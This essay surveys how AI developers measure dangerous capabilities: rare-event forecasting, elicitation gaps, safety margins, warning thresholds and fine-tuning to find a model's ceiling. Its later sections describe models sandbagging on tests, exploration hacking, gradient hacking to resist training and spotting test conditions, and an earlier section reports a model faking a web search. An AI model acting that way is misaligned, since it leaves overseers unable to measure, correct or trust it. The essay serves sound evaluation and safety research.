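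Multiplying small failure probabilities can support a claim of very high reliability only if the failures are independent. Aerospace engineers hoped to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote, so that the system would fail only if two versions failed together. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two particular versions fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But people make similar mistakes on hard problems, so the versions may fail together more often than that. Butler and Finelli point out that if joint failures really occurred once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show none, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. They conclude that testing can show such an assumption to be false but can never confirm it.

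Someone assessing a model can make the same mistake. If an attack needs three difficult steps and a model completes each in one run out of a hundred, multiplying the rates gives a one-in-a-million chance of completing all three. But the steps may depend on the same skill, in which case a model that completes one step in a run is more likely to complete the others. A better scaffold might also raise all three rates at once.

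Testing models is easier than testing aircraft software in some ways and harder in others. Many capability claims need a much looser limit than one in a billion, and a model's attempts can run in parallel. A few thousand failures may suffice where attempts are expensive for the attacker or each failure carries a risk of arrest. Testing models is harder because an attacker searches for the unusual prompt that works and can then use it every time, whereas an aircraft's inputs come from weather and pilots, who are not searching for the one input in a billion that crashes the software. A low average success rate over ordinary prompts is therefore little protection against an attacker.

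In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective newsletter article, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied that they had ever set one numerical limit for all software, because what testers can show depends on the system and on the evidence they can obtain. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but this shifted the doubt to whether the test equipment was sound and whether the automatic check for correct output (the "oracle") could be trusted. Capability testers face the same shift as computation gets cheaper. A million failed attempts are not good evidence that a model lacks a capability if the scoring program rejects correct solutions. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that they would now put more emphasis on stating a claim and the confidence in it separately, such as "a success rate below 0.1%, with 90% confidence", where the remaining 10% includes doubts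 about the test itself.

### Forecasting what a test is too small to show

Direct testing cannot measure very low rates, so some researchers extrapolate from small tests. A model that refuses a harmful request may have had a one-in-a-million chance of complying or a one-in-ten chance, and the refusal alone does not show which. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of complying the request's elicitation probability, and they study how the highest elicitation probability in a set of requests grows as the number of requests increases.

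Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). For many distributions, the highest scores rise in a roughly straight line with each tenfold increase in the number of requests. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The probabilities can grow quickly. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a probability of 10^−8, and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10^−4. The logarithm of the probability has halved, from −8 to −4. If it halves again with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 requests will have a probability of 1%, and the riskiest of 100,000 will have 10%. Testers who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 requests would almost certainly not have seen the behavior.

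To check the method, the researchers had a helpful-only model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with results from separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. In most of these experiments they computed the probability of one fixed harmful answer directly from the model's internal probabilities, which takes far less compute than sampling. Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 fell within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across their settings for the riskiest request, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

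This is good evidence that rare behaviour can follow a regular pattern, but over a limited range. The larger sets were at most a thousand times the size of the small ones, while companies handle billions of requests. Both sets also came from the same source, and Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model's answers or users who start using it in new ways. They forecast whether models would give harmful information or choose misaligned actions, not whether models could complete a long and difficult task. Testers have no comparable method for a 32-step network attack, where success does not depend on the probability of one fixed answer.

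OpenAI has made forecasts of this kind and checked them against real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a new model write the next reply in conversations that users had held with an older one. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in all. Before looking at the real data for GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions for 20 types of misbehaviour. They also predicted that any new type would appear in less than 0.003% of conversations, which is the limit the rule of three gives for 100,000 conversations without a case. An audit after release found no new type.

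Most of the estimates by Williams and colleagues were within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The main cause was that the simulated environment differed from the real one, so simulating more conversations would not have fixed the error. They estimate that with a perfect match their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They also accept that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably not include a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance that it would is about 10%.

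Other methods make the rare event more common, then correct the estimate for that change. Angell and colleagues sample from a version of the model altered to be less safe, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a related approach that learns where a model tends to fail and concentrates the questions there. It revealed that failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4 between models that all scored above 99.9%.

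Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the rate of rare behaviour in stages. They find prompts that produce mildly bad behaviour, search near those for worse, and multiply the proportions from each stage. Three stages at 10% each give a rate of one in a thousand, without thousands of random prompts. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers. But the rate applies to the artificial set of prompts they generated, and they warn against treating it as the rate in real use. The method also needs a measure that increases gradually. For capabilities, testers could count the steps completed in a simulated attack, but early steps are poor evidence about a later one that requires a different skill.

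These methods all reduce the number of attempts needed to estimate a small rate, but none covers a prompt, tool or training method outside the range the researchers chose to sample.

### Guarantees and forecasts

In the forum exchange on whether effective evaluations can exist, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research preferred probabilistic predictions to strict guarantees. Researchers would start from the effort already spent, such as $1 million and ten person-years, and estimate what capabilities ten, a hundred or a thousand times as much effort would bring out. They would also check how far off their past predictions were and allow for errors of that size.

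Giving up the guarantee is clearly right, because a run of failures is compatible with some nonzero success rate in the set-up tested and puts no limit on the success rate in other set-ups. The case for the predictions is weaker than the results of Jones and colleagues might suggest. Their forecasts extrapolate to more requests of the same kind, whereas Hobbhahn's would extrapolate to more effort and ingenuity behind the attempts. Progress from effort and ingenuity can come in jumps, as it did with the new scaffold for GPT-4 Turbo, and a smooth curve fitted to earlier effort would not have predicted that jump.

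Forecasters would also need a long record before anyone could rely on their ranges. Suppose they claim that the true value will exceed the upper end of their range at most 5% of the time. By the formula for zero successes, supporting that claim at 95% confidence would take 59 independent forecasts without a miss. After 20 without a miss, the true miss rate could still be 14%. Forecasts about many tasks for the same model would build the record faster, but one new technique could make them all wrong at once.

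Researchers also learn that a forecast was too low only if someone later gets the model to perform better than the forecast allowed. If nobody tries, the forecast counts as correct and the record looks better than it should. To keep the record accurate, researchers would have to go on testing old models with new methods, long after the developers had moved on to newer ones.

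## Safety margins for the effort testers did not make

Developers have to decide about new models long before anyone could build up such a record, so they use a cruder method. They add a safety margin to the score their testers measured to allow for the elicitation the testers did not do and for progress before the next test. If the total is below the level they consider dangerous, they treat the model as lacking the capability.

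The first part of that margin is a guess about the elicitation gap, the difference between the performance testers obtained and what they would have obtained with more or better elicitation. The main evidence for the gap's size comes from cases in which someone tested a model, tried harder and tested it again.

### Gaps measured before 2025

The best-known gap comes from Project Naptime, and its original figures differ slightly from the usual summary. Glazunov and Brand (2024), the Google researchers who reported it, explain that a partly successful answer earned half a point. GPT-4 Turbo's 5% on buffer overflows was therefore an average score, not the share of programs it fully exploited. When they reran the old prompt, the model scored 2% on a single attempt and 20% on the best of 20, all from partial answers.

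The old set-up gave the model an entire program and asked for one input string, without letting it reason first or run the program. Naptime let the model reason at length, gave it a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger, and checked its answers automatically. These changes account for the rise to 71% on a single attempt of up to 16 steps, and to 100% on the best of ten.

The same scaffold helped much less elsewhere. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, rose from 1% to 4% on a single attempt. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash reached only 26% on the best of 20 attempts, but 72% after the researchers added one sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability. On a related set of tests, where the aim is to crash a program, Glazunov and Brand used the same crash detector in both set-ups and removed an unintended easy solution. GPT-4 Turbo then rose from 26% to 32% on a single attempt, a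 gain of 6 points compared with 69 on the previous test.

METR's 2024 study measured the gap in stages. Its 195 tasks were moderately easy jobs for an agent, such as building a small web server, repairing a misconfigured computer or answering questions that required web research. With a simple scaffold, GPT-4 completed 5% of them before post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. OpenAI's post-training had raised this to 30% by the June 2023 version. METR then improved the scaffold, adding tools for browsing and editing files. In the final version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second copy, fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them. The success rate rose to 38%. The 30% and 38% figures were each uncertain by about six points either way, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

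METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically better as an agent once its developer has competently post-trained it. Its tests could have overstated or understated how much improvement is possible. METR kept some groups of tasks only because an earlier agent sometimes succeeded at them, which tends to exaggerate differences between agents. But its researchers could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, they left out several known techniques, and OpenAI may have optimised the model more for ordinary tasks like these than for dangerous ones. METR expected substantial room for improvement to remain.

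A gain in percentage points on one test is hard to translate to another. A 2023 paper by Davidson and colleagues instead expresses each gain as the increase in training computation that would have produced the same improvement. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) cites that paper as evidence of how far new techniques can go. AISI uses the same unit when it estimates that elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation. METR made a rougher comparison of the same kind, in which OpenAI's post-training improved performance about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

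### Larger budgets and better scaffolds since 2025

Until late 2025, testers rarely gained much by letting a model work longer on a hacking task. Models lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a mistake, so a bigger token budget mostly prolonged failed attempts. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reports that the models released in November 2025 could make productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million, and each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. A run with the 50-million limit cost only about $10 on average and always less than $60.

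A fixed token limit understates an agent's ability most on long tasks. In AISI's data on hacking and software tasks, the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take: thousands for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. The limit therefore cuts off long tasks, such as a real attack on a company's network, before short ones.

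Outside cybersecurity, the results are mixed. McFadyen and colleagues compared each benchmark's usual budget with a much larger one and averaged the gain across six models.

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget tested | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
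| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversation) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets are already large. AISI puts the gain on software tasks at about 25% when measured from 1 million tokens. The gain always depends on how much effort testers have already made, so a margin taken from one study can be far too small for a test that started with less. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain also depended on feedback: it was 15.5 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and 8.3 points when it was not.

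A model that runs out of tokens would not necessarily have succeeded with more. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model hit its token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Its success rate hardly changed when the researchers simulated much larger limits, and they suspected that it was using tokens without making progress. Higher spending does not reliably bring better results either. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on Cybench rose with spending, but that the best score on a test of defensive security work came from a model that cost less to run than some of its rivals.

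Researchers often measure the effect of a budget by running a model once with a high limit and noting how much it had used when it succeeded. They then use the same run to estimate results for every smaller budget, which makes the comparison cleaner. But a model told it had only a tenth of the tokens might have worked differently, so this method can exaggerate how much a larger budget helps. METR also calculated its results at smaller budgets after the fact, and hoped to try agents that are told their budgets and plan accordingly.

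The choice of scaffold also still affects results. In February 2026, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to speed up a piece of low-level machine-learning code. The best result was 190 times the original speed with the standard scaffold and 427 times with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 8 hours to reach 200 times and about 40 hours to reach 300 times. Changing the scaffold therefore raised the result from the equivalent of just under a working day of expert effort to more than a working week. Anthropic judged the model to be below its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that the margin to that threshold "is unclear".

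### METR's procedure for deciding what to fix

No team has time to try everything, so METR wrote its 2024 guidelines to help testers estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further elicitation, without doing all of it themselves. METR intended the guidelines for an evaluation that a small team could finish in about a month for a few million dollars.

Testers start with two sets of tasks, a development suite to practise on and a test suite for the final score. They then do basic elicitation, fine-tuning the model to follow instructions and use tools, and giving it the best scaffold available. The scaffold must at least let the model reason step by step, use a command line and keep track of a long task. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, testers use the one that performs best.

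Next they read the failed runs and sort the failures into three kinds.

| Kind of failure | Example | On the development suite | On the test suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses | Fix all of them | Fix and rerun, repair and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Make a serious attempt to fix them | Leave them as failures |
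| Tradeoff | The model checks its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Improve the agent, or decide to correct these by hand | Correct them by hand if that was the decision, otherwise leave them |

A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. METR suggests that a failure may be spurious if an attentive person without expertise could spot and correct the mistake, or if the model keeps making it in the same direction, for example by always assuming that tasks are easier than they are. A failure reflects a tradeoff if the easy fix would help on this task but do harm on others, as when telling a model to check its work less would let it finish this task but cause careless errors on the next.

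Testers stop working on the development suite when they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five biggest causes if new types keep turning up. The rules for the test suite are stricter because repairing real failures there would give the model part of the answer. Testers still fix spurious failures, since a software bug would otherwise be mistaken for a limit on the model's ability.

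Testers also look for signs that a test went wrong. The success rate should fall from nearly 100% on the easiest tasks to nearly zero on the hardest, and a model that fails many easy tasks has probably had poor elicitation. If decisions to drop or repeat runs lower the total score, METR treats that as a sign that someone is gaming the test. Testers check the whole procedure by applying it to a familiar model such as GPT-4 and seeing whether the score is about what they expected.

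At the end, the testers write a report explaining why the model fell short on each run that did not earn full marks. They declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, that they do not expect another team to do significantly better, and that their safety margin is large enough. METR would ideally have others check these declarations later. A second team would try to beat the score, and researchers would compare the projected performance with the performance people actually got from the model.

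This later check is the most valuable step, but METR recommends it only as an ideal. A second team's result shows whether the beliefs the testers declared were right, and a series of such results would give the method an error rate. Much of the earlier sorting also depends on the testers' imagination, because they count a failure as real when they can't see an obvious way to fix it.

Still, the procedure would have prevented the most famous error. A set-up in which GPT-4 Turbo could not reason or run the program falls below METR's minimum, so the 5% would not have counted as a measurement of the model's ability. This suggests that margins after competent elicitation can be smaller than the Naptime result implies. They probably should not be very small, though, because the experimental scaffold more than doubled Claude Opus 4.6's best result even after Anthropic had refined its prompts by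 studying failures.

### Working out a margin

Suppose a developer decides that a model would be dangerous if it could complete 50% of a set of tasks, and testers measure 30%. Adding a safety margin of 8 points gives a projected score of 38%, so the model passes, but a margin of 25 points gives 55%, so it fails.

Both margins could come from METR's study. METR's work on the scaffold added 8 points to GPT-4's score, and OpenAI's post-training had added about 25. For a model that has already had good post-training, 8 looks like the better precedent. But AISI gives an example of a model that also gains 25 points, succeeding at 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If the testers stopped at a small budget and users will not, the larger margin is the right one. The developer has to decide which past effort most resembles the effort its testers left out, and in this example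 that choice determines the verdict.

The measured score is also uncertain. If the 30% could be six points too low, as in METR's study, a margin of 14 points is enough to bring the projection to 50%. Under METR's example protocol, testers repeat the tasks until the whole 95% range lies below the threshold, or else treat the model as having crossed it.

It also matters whether the margin is added to a score or multiplied by it. GPT-4's rise from 30% to 38% was a gain of 8 points, or about 27%. On the buffer overflows, GPT-4 Turbo scored 2% with the old prompt. Adding 8 points gives 10%, while raising the score by the same proportion as GPT-4's gives 2.5%. Even adding 25 points gives only 27%, and the model scored 71% with Naptime. Developers most want reassurance when scores are low, but a margin taken from the middle of another test's scale may offer very little protection there.

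Allowances are easier to combine when they are expressed as increases in training computation. If later elicitation could improve performance as much as a fivefold increase in computation, and the developer plans to scale up fourfold before testing again, the margin has to cover a twentyfold increase. At the upper end of AISI's range, where elicitation is equivalent to a twentyfold increase, the margin has to cover an eightyfold increase. This assumes that elicitation and training improve the dangerous skill in the same proportion as they improve the benchmark, which the crash tests give some reason to doubt.

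A developer can also reverse the calculation to estimate what an attacker would have to spend. In AISI's example, the score rises by 25 points as the budget grows 25-fold, which is about 5.4 points per doubling. If that rate continued, going from 30% to 50% would take 3.7 more doublings, or about 650 million tokens per attempt. AISI's most expensive run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost less than $60, so at the same price the larger attempt would cost less than $800. Nobody has checked whether the trend continues that far, and it must slow eventually because no score can exceed 100%. But the developer can still use the estimate to discuss whether the attackers it worries about would spend $800.

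The size of the margin also depends on the score it is added to. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it estimates their time horizons, because without the limit recent models succeed too often for a horizon to be calculated. It acknowledges that the limit and its simple scaffold understate what the models can do. The resulting estimates are reasonable for comparing models, but an upper bound on capability requires either a test with a larger token budget or a much larger margin.

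### Warning thresholds

Developers can build the margin into the test in advance by setting a warning threshold, a score below the danger level that triggers safeguards or closer study. If D is the danger level, e the allowance for further elicitation and g the allowance for progress before the next test, the warning threshold is

W = D − e − g

If D is 50%, e is 8 points and g is 12 points, W is 30%. The model in the example reaches the warning threshold, although it passed when the margin covered only elicitation.

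The second allowance is needed because nobody can test a model continuously during development. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe the usual practice. Developers set a buffer either in months or in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computation. They then choose test results that would show a model is at least that far from the danger level.

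A safety margin measured in months is easier to plan with, but the amount of progress models make in that time can change. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, AISI had estimated that the time horizon of the best models on its hacking tasks was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing 2.4-fold in six months. When it compared budgets for models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Making the 4.7-month trend 60% steeper gives a fourfold increase in six months. A developer that based its safety margin on the low-budget trend would therefore make it too small.

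METR's 2024 protocol set a deliberately cautious threshold. It groups tasks into levels, each four times as long as the one below, and combines a model's success rates across the levels into a single task length. METR judged that a model scoring below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe through acting autonomously, even after a further fourfold scale-up. It defended such caution by arguing that a false alarm would often require only a pause and some better tests. That was a good argument when models were well below the threshold. But METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, made with a different method, was 11.3 hours, and a threshold that every new model exceeds is no longer useful as a warning.

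Companies have published little to justify the thresholds they use. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management, graded the written commitments 12 companies had made by late 2025. They say thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. No company had shown in advance that its thresholds and safeguards together would keep the risk within the limit it accepted. Anthropic and Microsoft shared the highest mark, 50%, for taking later improvements in elicitation into account, while seven companies scored 10% or less. Ten scored 10% or less on monitoring changes outside the company, such as the falling cost of elicitation.

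These marks measure written commitments, and a company may do more than it has promised. But outsiders can't judge whether a margin is large enough unless the company states the margin's size and explains how it chose that size.

### How far past gaps can guide the next margin

Developers have little evidence for justifying a particular margin. The measured gaps range from almost nothing to 69 points, and the largest and one of the smallest came from the same model and scaffold. The sample is also biased, because people are more likely to publish an improvement than a failed attempt to find one, which makes typical gaps look larger than they are. But every published gap reflects only the best technique anyone had tried, so the full gap may be larger, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

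Gaps also change between model generations. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off early, while the newer ones generally kept improving with larger budgets. A margin based on last year's model will therefore tend to be too small for this year's, at least where extra computation helps.

If testers knew when elicitation was complete, they would need no margin for it. Shah and colleagues see no clear boundary, since there will always be some way to improve a model's performance on a task. A cautious rule would have testers put in more effort, weighted for quality, than an attacker is likely to, but they think this probably asks too much and would take effort away from better uses. They leave the right amount of effort as an open question.

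For computation alone, testers do have something like a stopping rule. McFadyen and colleagues calculate how steeply the score is still rising at the largest budget tested. If y(c) is the score at the budget limit c and y(c/2) the score at half of it, the slope is

g = [y(c) − y(c/2)] / log₁₀ 2

in points per tenfold increase in tokens. They count a curve as nearly flat when g is below 1, which means that the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. In AISI's example of a score rising from 5% to 30%, g is about 18. All ten models on AISI's set of short hacking tasks were still above the cut-off at 50 million tokens, so those tests had not found a ceiling even for the one set-up they used.

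A flat curve needs interpreting too, because models can level off for different reasons. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, both the oldest and the newest of five models had levelled off. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had apparently run out of ability early in the attack, while the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, was already completing most of the steps. Sonnet 4.5's flat curve is decent evidence that more tokens alone would not have helped, but it doesn't show whether a better scaffold would have.

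Irregular's rule instead divides the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success is high with a very small budget, because hardly any attempt succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests that testers look for the budget with the lowest cost per success, where they learn the most for their money. A thrifty attacker would choose the same budget. But an attacker who needs one success and cares little about cost could spend well beyond it, so it is a poor place to stop when the aim is to find the most a model can do.

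Barnett and Thiergart's objection, that milder abilities need not appear before the dangerous one, also applies to warning thresholds. They say developers rely on overlapping tests, where each passed test covers a certain amount of further scaling and the next must take place before scaling exceeds that amount. They point out that this scheme fails if the step from the warning sign to the dangerous ability is shorter than the interval between tests. They add that a better elicitation method could make it fail without any new training, by improving a model at the easy task and the dangerous one at once. Naptime was that kind of improvement. It raised the model's score on the buffer overflows from 2% to 71% in one step, so a threshold of 20% would have given no warning.

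A margin does not have to cover every future technique if testers will return soon with the latest ones, and a developer that runs the model on its own servers can add safeguards when a new result makes them necessary. Shah and colleagues base their approach on rough continuity, the assumption that general capabilities will not make large jumps while inputs such as computation and research effort grow gradually. They explicitly do not assume steady progress from month to month, because AI systems may start to speed up AI research.

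If they are right, companies should time their tests by the growth of those inputs and use fixed dates only as a backstop. Some companies' written commitments come close to this. According to SaferAI, Anthropic tied its tests both to fixed intervals and to increases in computation, and the Korean company Naver promised to test every three months or whenever performance had grown sixfold. Microsoft promised to test again at least every six months, partly to catch progress in fine-tuning and tools. Seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on this point.

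The evidence for continuity is good for averages but weaker for single tasks. Scores on AISI's set of hacking tasks rise smoothly with the budget, and AISI suggests this is because each increase brings some longer tasks within reach. A model may still go quite suddenly from failing one of those tasks to completing it. If the danger lies in one long operation, a smooth average gives only indirect warning of it. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend counting milestones within a task, so that testers can see a model making progress before it can complete the whole task.

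Testing again is useful only while the developer can still act on the result. Once the developer has released a model's weights openly, or a thief has copied them, new safeguards on the developer's servers do not apply to those copies. The margin then has to cover everything people will learn to do with the model for as long as anyone uses it, including by training it further on the dangerous task, and no published gap is a sound basis for a margin that large.

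Barnett and Thiergart accept that, for misuse, thorough testing before release could catch even a sudden jump in ability. But a powerful misaligned model might do damage during training or while the company is using it internally, before the next scheduled test.

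## Fine-tuning a model for the dangerous task to find its ceiling

A developer can test some of what further training might add by training the model on the dangerous task, or on something close to it, and measuring how well it performs. If the model still fails after a serious attempt to make it succeed, poor prompting is a much less likely explanation.

### Why a failure after training counts for more

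People who write prompts can try only the approaches they think of. Fine-tuning automates much of the search. In supervised fine-tuning, testers collect examples of the task done well, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make such answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a person or program grades them, and the algorithm makes the better kinds of attempt more likely. Each adjustment has the form

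w ← w − η∇L(w)

where w is the list of weights, L(w) is the loss (a number that falls as the model does better) and η sets the size of the step. The gradient, ∇L(w), gives the effect on the loss of a tiny change in each weight. Nobody needs to know why the model was failing, because the algorithm follows whatever slope leads to better results.

*Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, points out that a model trained to refuse harmful requests may keep refusing across many kinds of prompts but stops after very little fine-tuning.

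Training raises the detection probability in the Bayesian calculation for failed tests, so a failure is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability. Suppose testers think a model is 30% likely to have this ability. If prompting would reveal it half the time, a failed test leaves about an 18% chance that the model has it. If training would reveal it 90% of the time, a failed test leaves about a 4% chance. To rely on the lower figure, testers have to justify the 90% estimate.

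Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, made an early case for such tests in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023) by asking what testers must assume to trust each kind of result. If they only prompt the model, they must assume that it isn't underperforming on purpose, and the test provides no evidence for that. If they use reinforcement learning, they must rule out exploration hacking, in which the model never makes the attempts that would earn a reward, so training has nothing to reinforce.

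Supervised fine-tuning avoids that problem because the testers supply the good answers. A model could still resist it through gradient hacking, which means arranging its own workings so that training cannot change them as intended. For example, a model might perform terribly whenever its goal changes, so that any small change to the goal increases the loss. Hubinger thought gradient hacking was so difficult that testers could probably trust supervised fine-tuning until models were well beyond human ability, unless a model could edit its own weights or store commitments in a database.

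Supervised fine-tuning needs people who can produce good answers, whereas reinforcement learning only needs people who can recognise them. Hubinger suggests starting with weak human examples and then using reinforcement learning to improve on them. This works as long as the model cannot identify which tasks people can demonstrate. Otherwise, it could underperform only on the tasks they can't.

### The argument, premise by premise

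Joshua Clymer, writing for Redwood Research in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, sets out what has to be true for fine-tuning to give an upper bound. Testers divide their tasks into a training set, on which they fine-tune the model, and a test set, on which they measure it. The argument has three premises:

1. If the model would underperform on the test set, it would also underperform on the training set.
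2. The training signal penalises underperformance, so that better attempts earn a higher reward or a lower loss.
3. Training removes the underperformance that it penalises.

If all three hold, the trained model's test score should be close to the best it would do in real use, and a safety margin can cover a small shortfall. Clymer also lists two causes of underperformance that need not be deliberate: a lingering aversion to harmful tasks, and a habit of answering as a person would when the model could do better.

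Randomly splitting tasks into training and test sets is the obvious way to satisfy the first premise. This works when there are many tasks, but dangerous tasks are scarce. Clymer imagines ten of them, split in half. If the model underperforms on only one, there is a 50% chance that this task lands in the test set, where the model isn't trained on it. If it underperforms on two, there is a 22% chance that both land in the test set.

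Such selective underperformance might stand out, because a model that does well on hard tasks and badly on one easier task looks suspicious. Underperforming on many tasks would be less conspicuous but would give training more chances to correct it. People can spot underperformance this way only if they know roughly what score to expect. Clymer has no idea, for instance, how well a model should be able to manipulate its own internal activity to fool a monitoring tool.

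Testers may also deliberately make the training and test sets different, so that the training does not teach the skill they want to measure. Clymer notes that even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn to behave harmfully whenever "2024" appeared in its prompt. Its success would be little evidence of what it could do before the training. Separating the sets reduces this problem, but makes underperformance on the test set more likely to survive the training.

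Supervised fine-tuning has another weakness, even when the data is split randomly between training and testing. The model continues human-written text during training but its own text during the test. If it can tell the two apart, it could imitate the examples faithfully in training and still underperform in the test. To address this, testers can splice human passages into the model's text at irregular points, or check whether the model is suspiciously better at predicting good answers than at writing them.

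### Where people cannot show or grade good work

Whether training penalises underperformance depends on the people or programs that supply the examples and grades. Demonstrations pull a model towards the demonstrator's level, which may be below the model's own. A grader cannot reward a difference in quality that it does not detect, and a model trained on inaccurate grades may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes instead of doing the task well.

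Extra human effort can postpone this problem. A person can spend a week preparing or checking an action that an agent produces in five minutes, so Clymer thinks the problem may become widespread only once models are highly superhuman. But a model that is worse than people at most things can still be better at a few. For example, it might identify the owner of an anonymous social media account from their writing style, a connection that a tester in a hurry would probably miss.

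Training on human demonstrations can also hold a model back when its best strategy differs from a person's. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants. An agent trained to work as those people did might do worse. A reader of Hubinger's essay gave the example of the arcade game Q*bert, in which a training algorithm had found a bug that made skilled play unnecessary. A model trained on recordings of expert players might never match that algorithm's score. Hubinger agreed that doing a task and doing it as humans do are separate capabilities, and a model can be misused whichever way it does the task.

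Reinforcement learning can discover unfamiliar strategies, but only if the model tries them. If every attempt scores zero, the algorithm has nothing to learn from, and the training run provides no more evidence than the same number of failed attempts without training. A strategy that the model tries once in a million attempts has a 99% chance of never appearing in 10,000. Partial credit can help, and so can people who suggest strategies and check that the model carries them out competently. Clymer sketches an automated version, in which one model proposes strategies, another checks the execution, and a person steps in when the results look suspiciously poor. That still assumes somebody can think of the right strategy, or at least recognise it.

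### Whether training removes what it penalises

Deliberate underperformance takes extra reasoning, such as "this is a test, so I should do badly". Training will probably remove that reasoning if doing so lowers the loss, and a few examples may be enough, as they are for removing refusals. Researchers can check this with password-locked models, whose hidden abilities they already know.

Fine-tuning can also fail in ordinary ways. Expert demonstrations are expensive, and a handful may be too few. Rare underperformance has little effect on the loss, so training may not correct it. If a model deliberately fails one task in 1,000, correcting this raises its average score by at most 0.1 percentage points, yet that one task could be the dangerous one. Some abilities may also arise without direct training. A future model might be able to learn on the job over a month after practising only over days,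 and developers might have no workable way to train month-long learning directly. Clymer worries more about failures like these than about gradient hacking.

Attempts to make safeguards survive fine-tuning provide some indirect evidence on gradient hacking. One method, TAR, directly optimises the weights for this purpose, but a few hundred steps of further training can still undo it. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* infers that current models would struggle to resist supervised fine-tuning, because a model can affect only its own activity and outputs, while researchers can also change the training process. The argument is reasonable for today's models, but it depends on the model not being much more intelligent than the researchers, and better resistance methods would weaken it. It also does not cover reinforcement learning.

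Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* gives a less confident assessment of sandbagging in general. It predicts that training will easily stop sandbagging in some domains but offers little hope for others. A claim that fine-tuning has found a model's ceiling therefore needs evidence for the particular task, and showing that fine-tuning removes refusals is not enough.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

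OpenAI used this approach before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Anyone can download and retrain these open-weight models, and OpenAI could not recall them or add safeguards after release. Testing only the released version would have missed the main danger. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as an attacker might, to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

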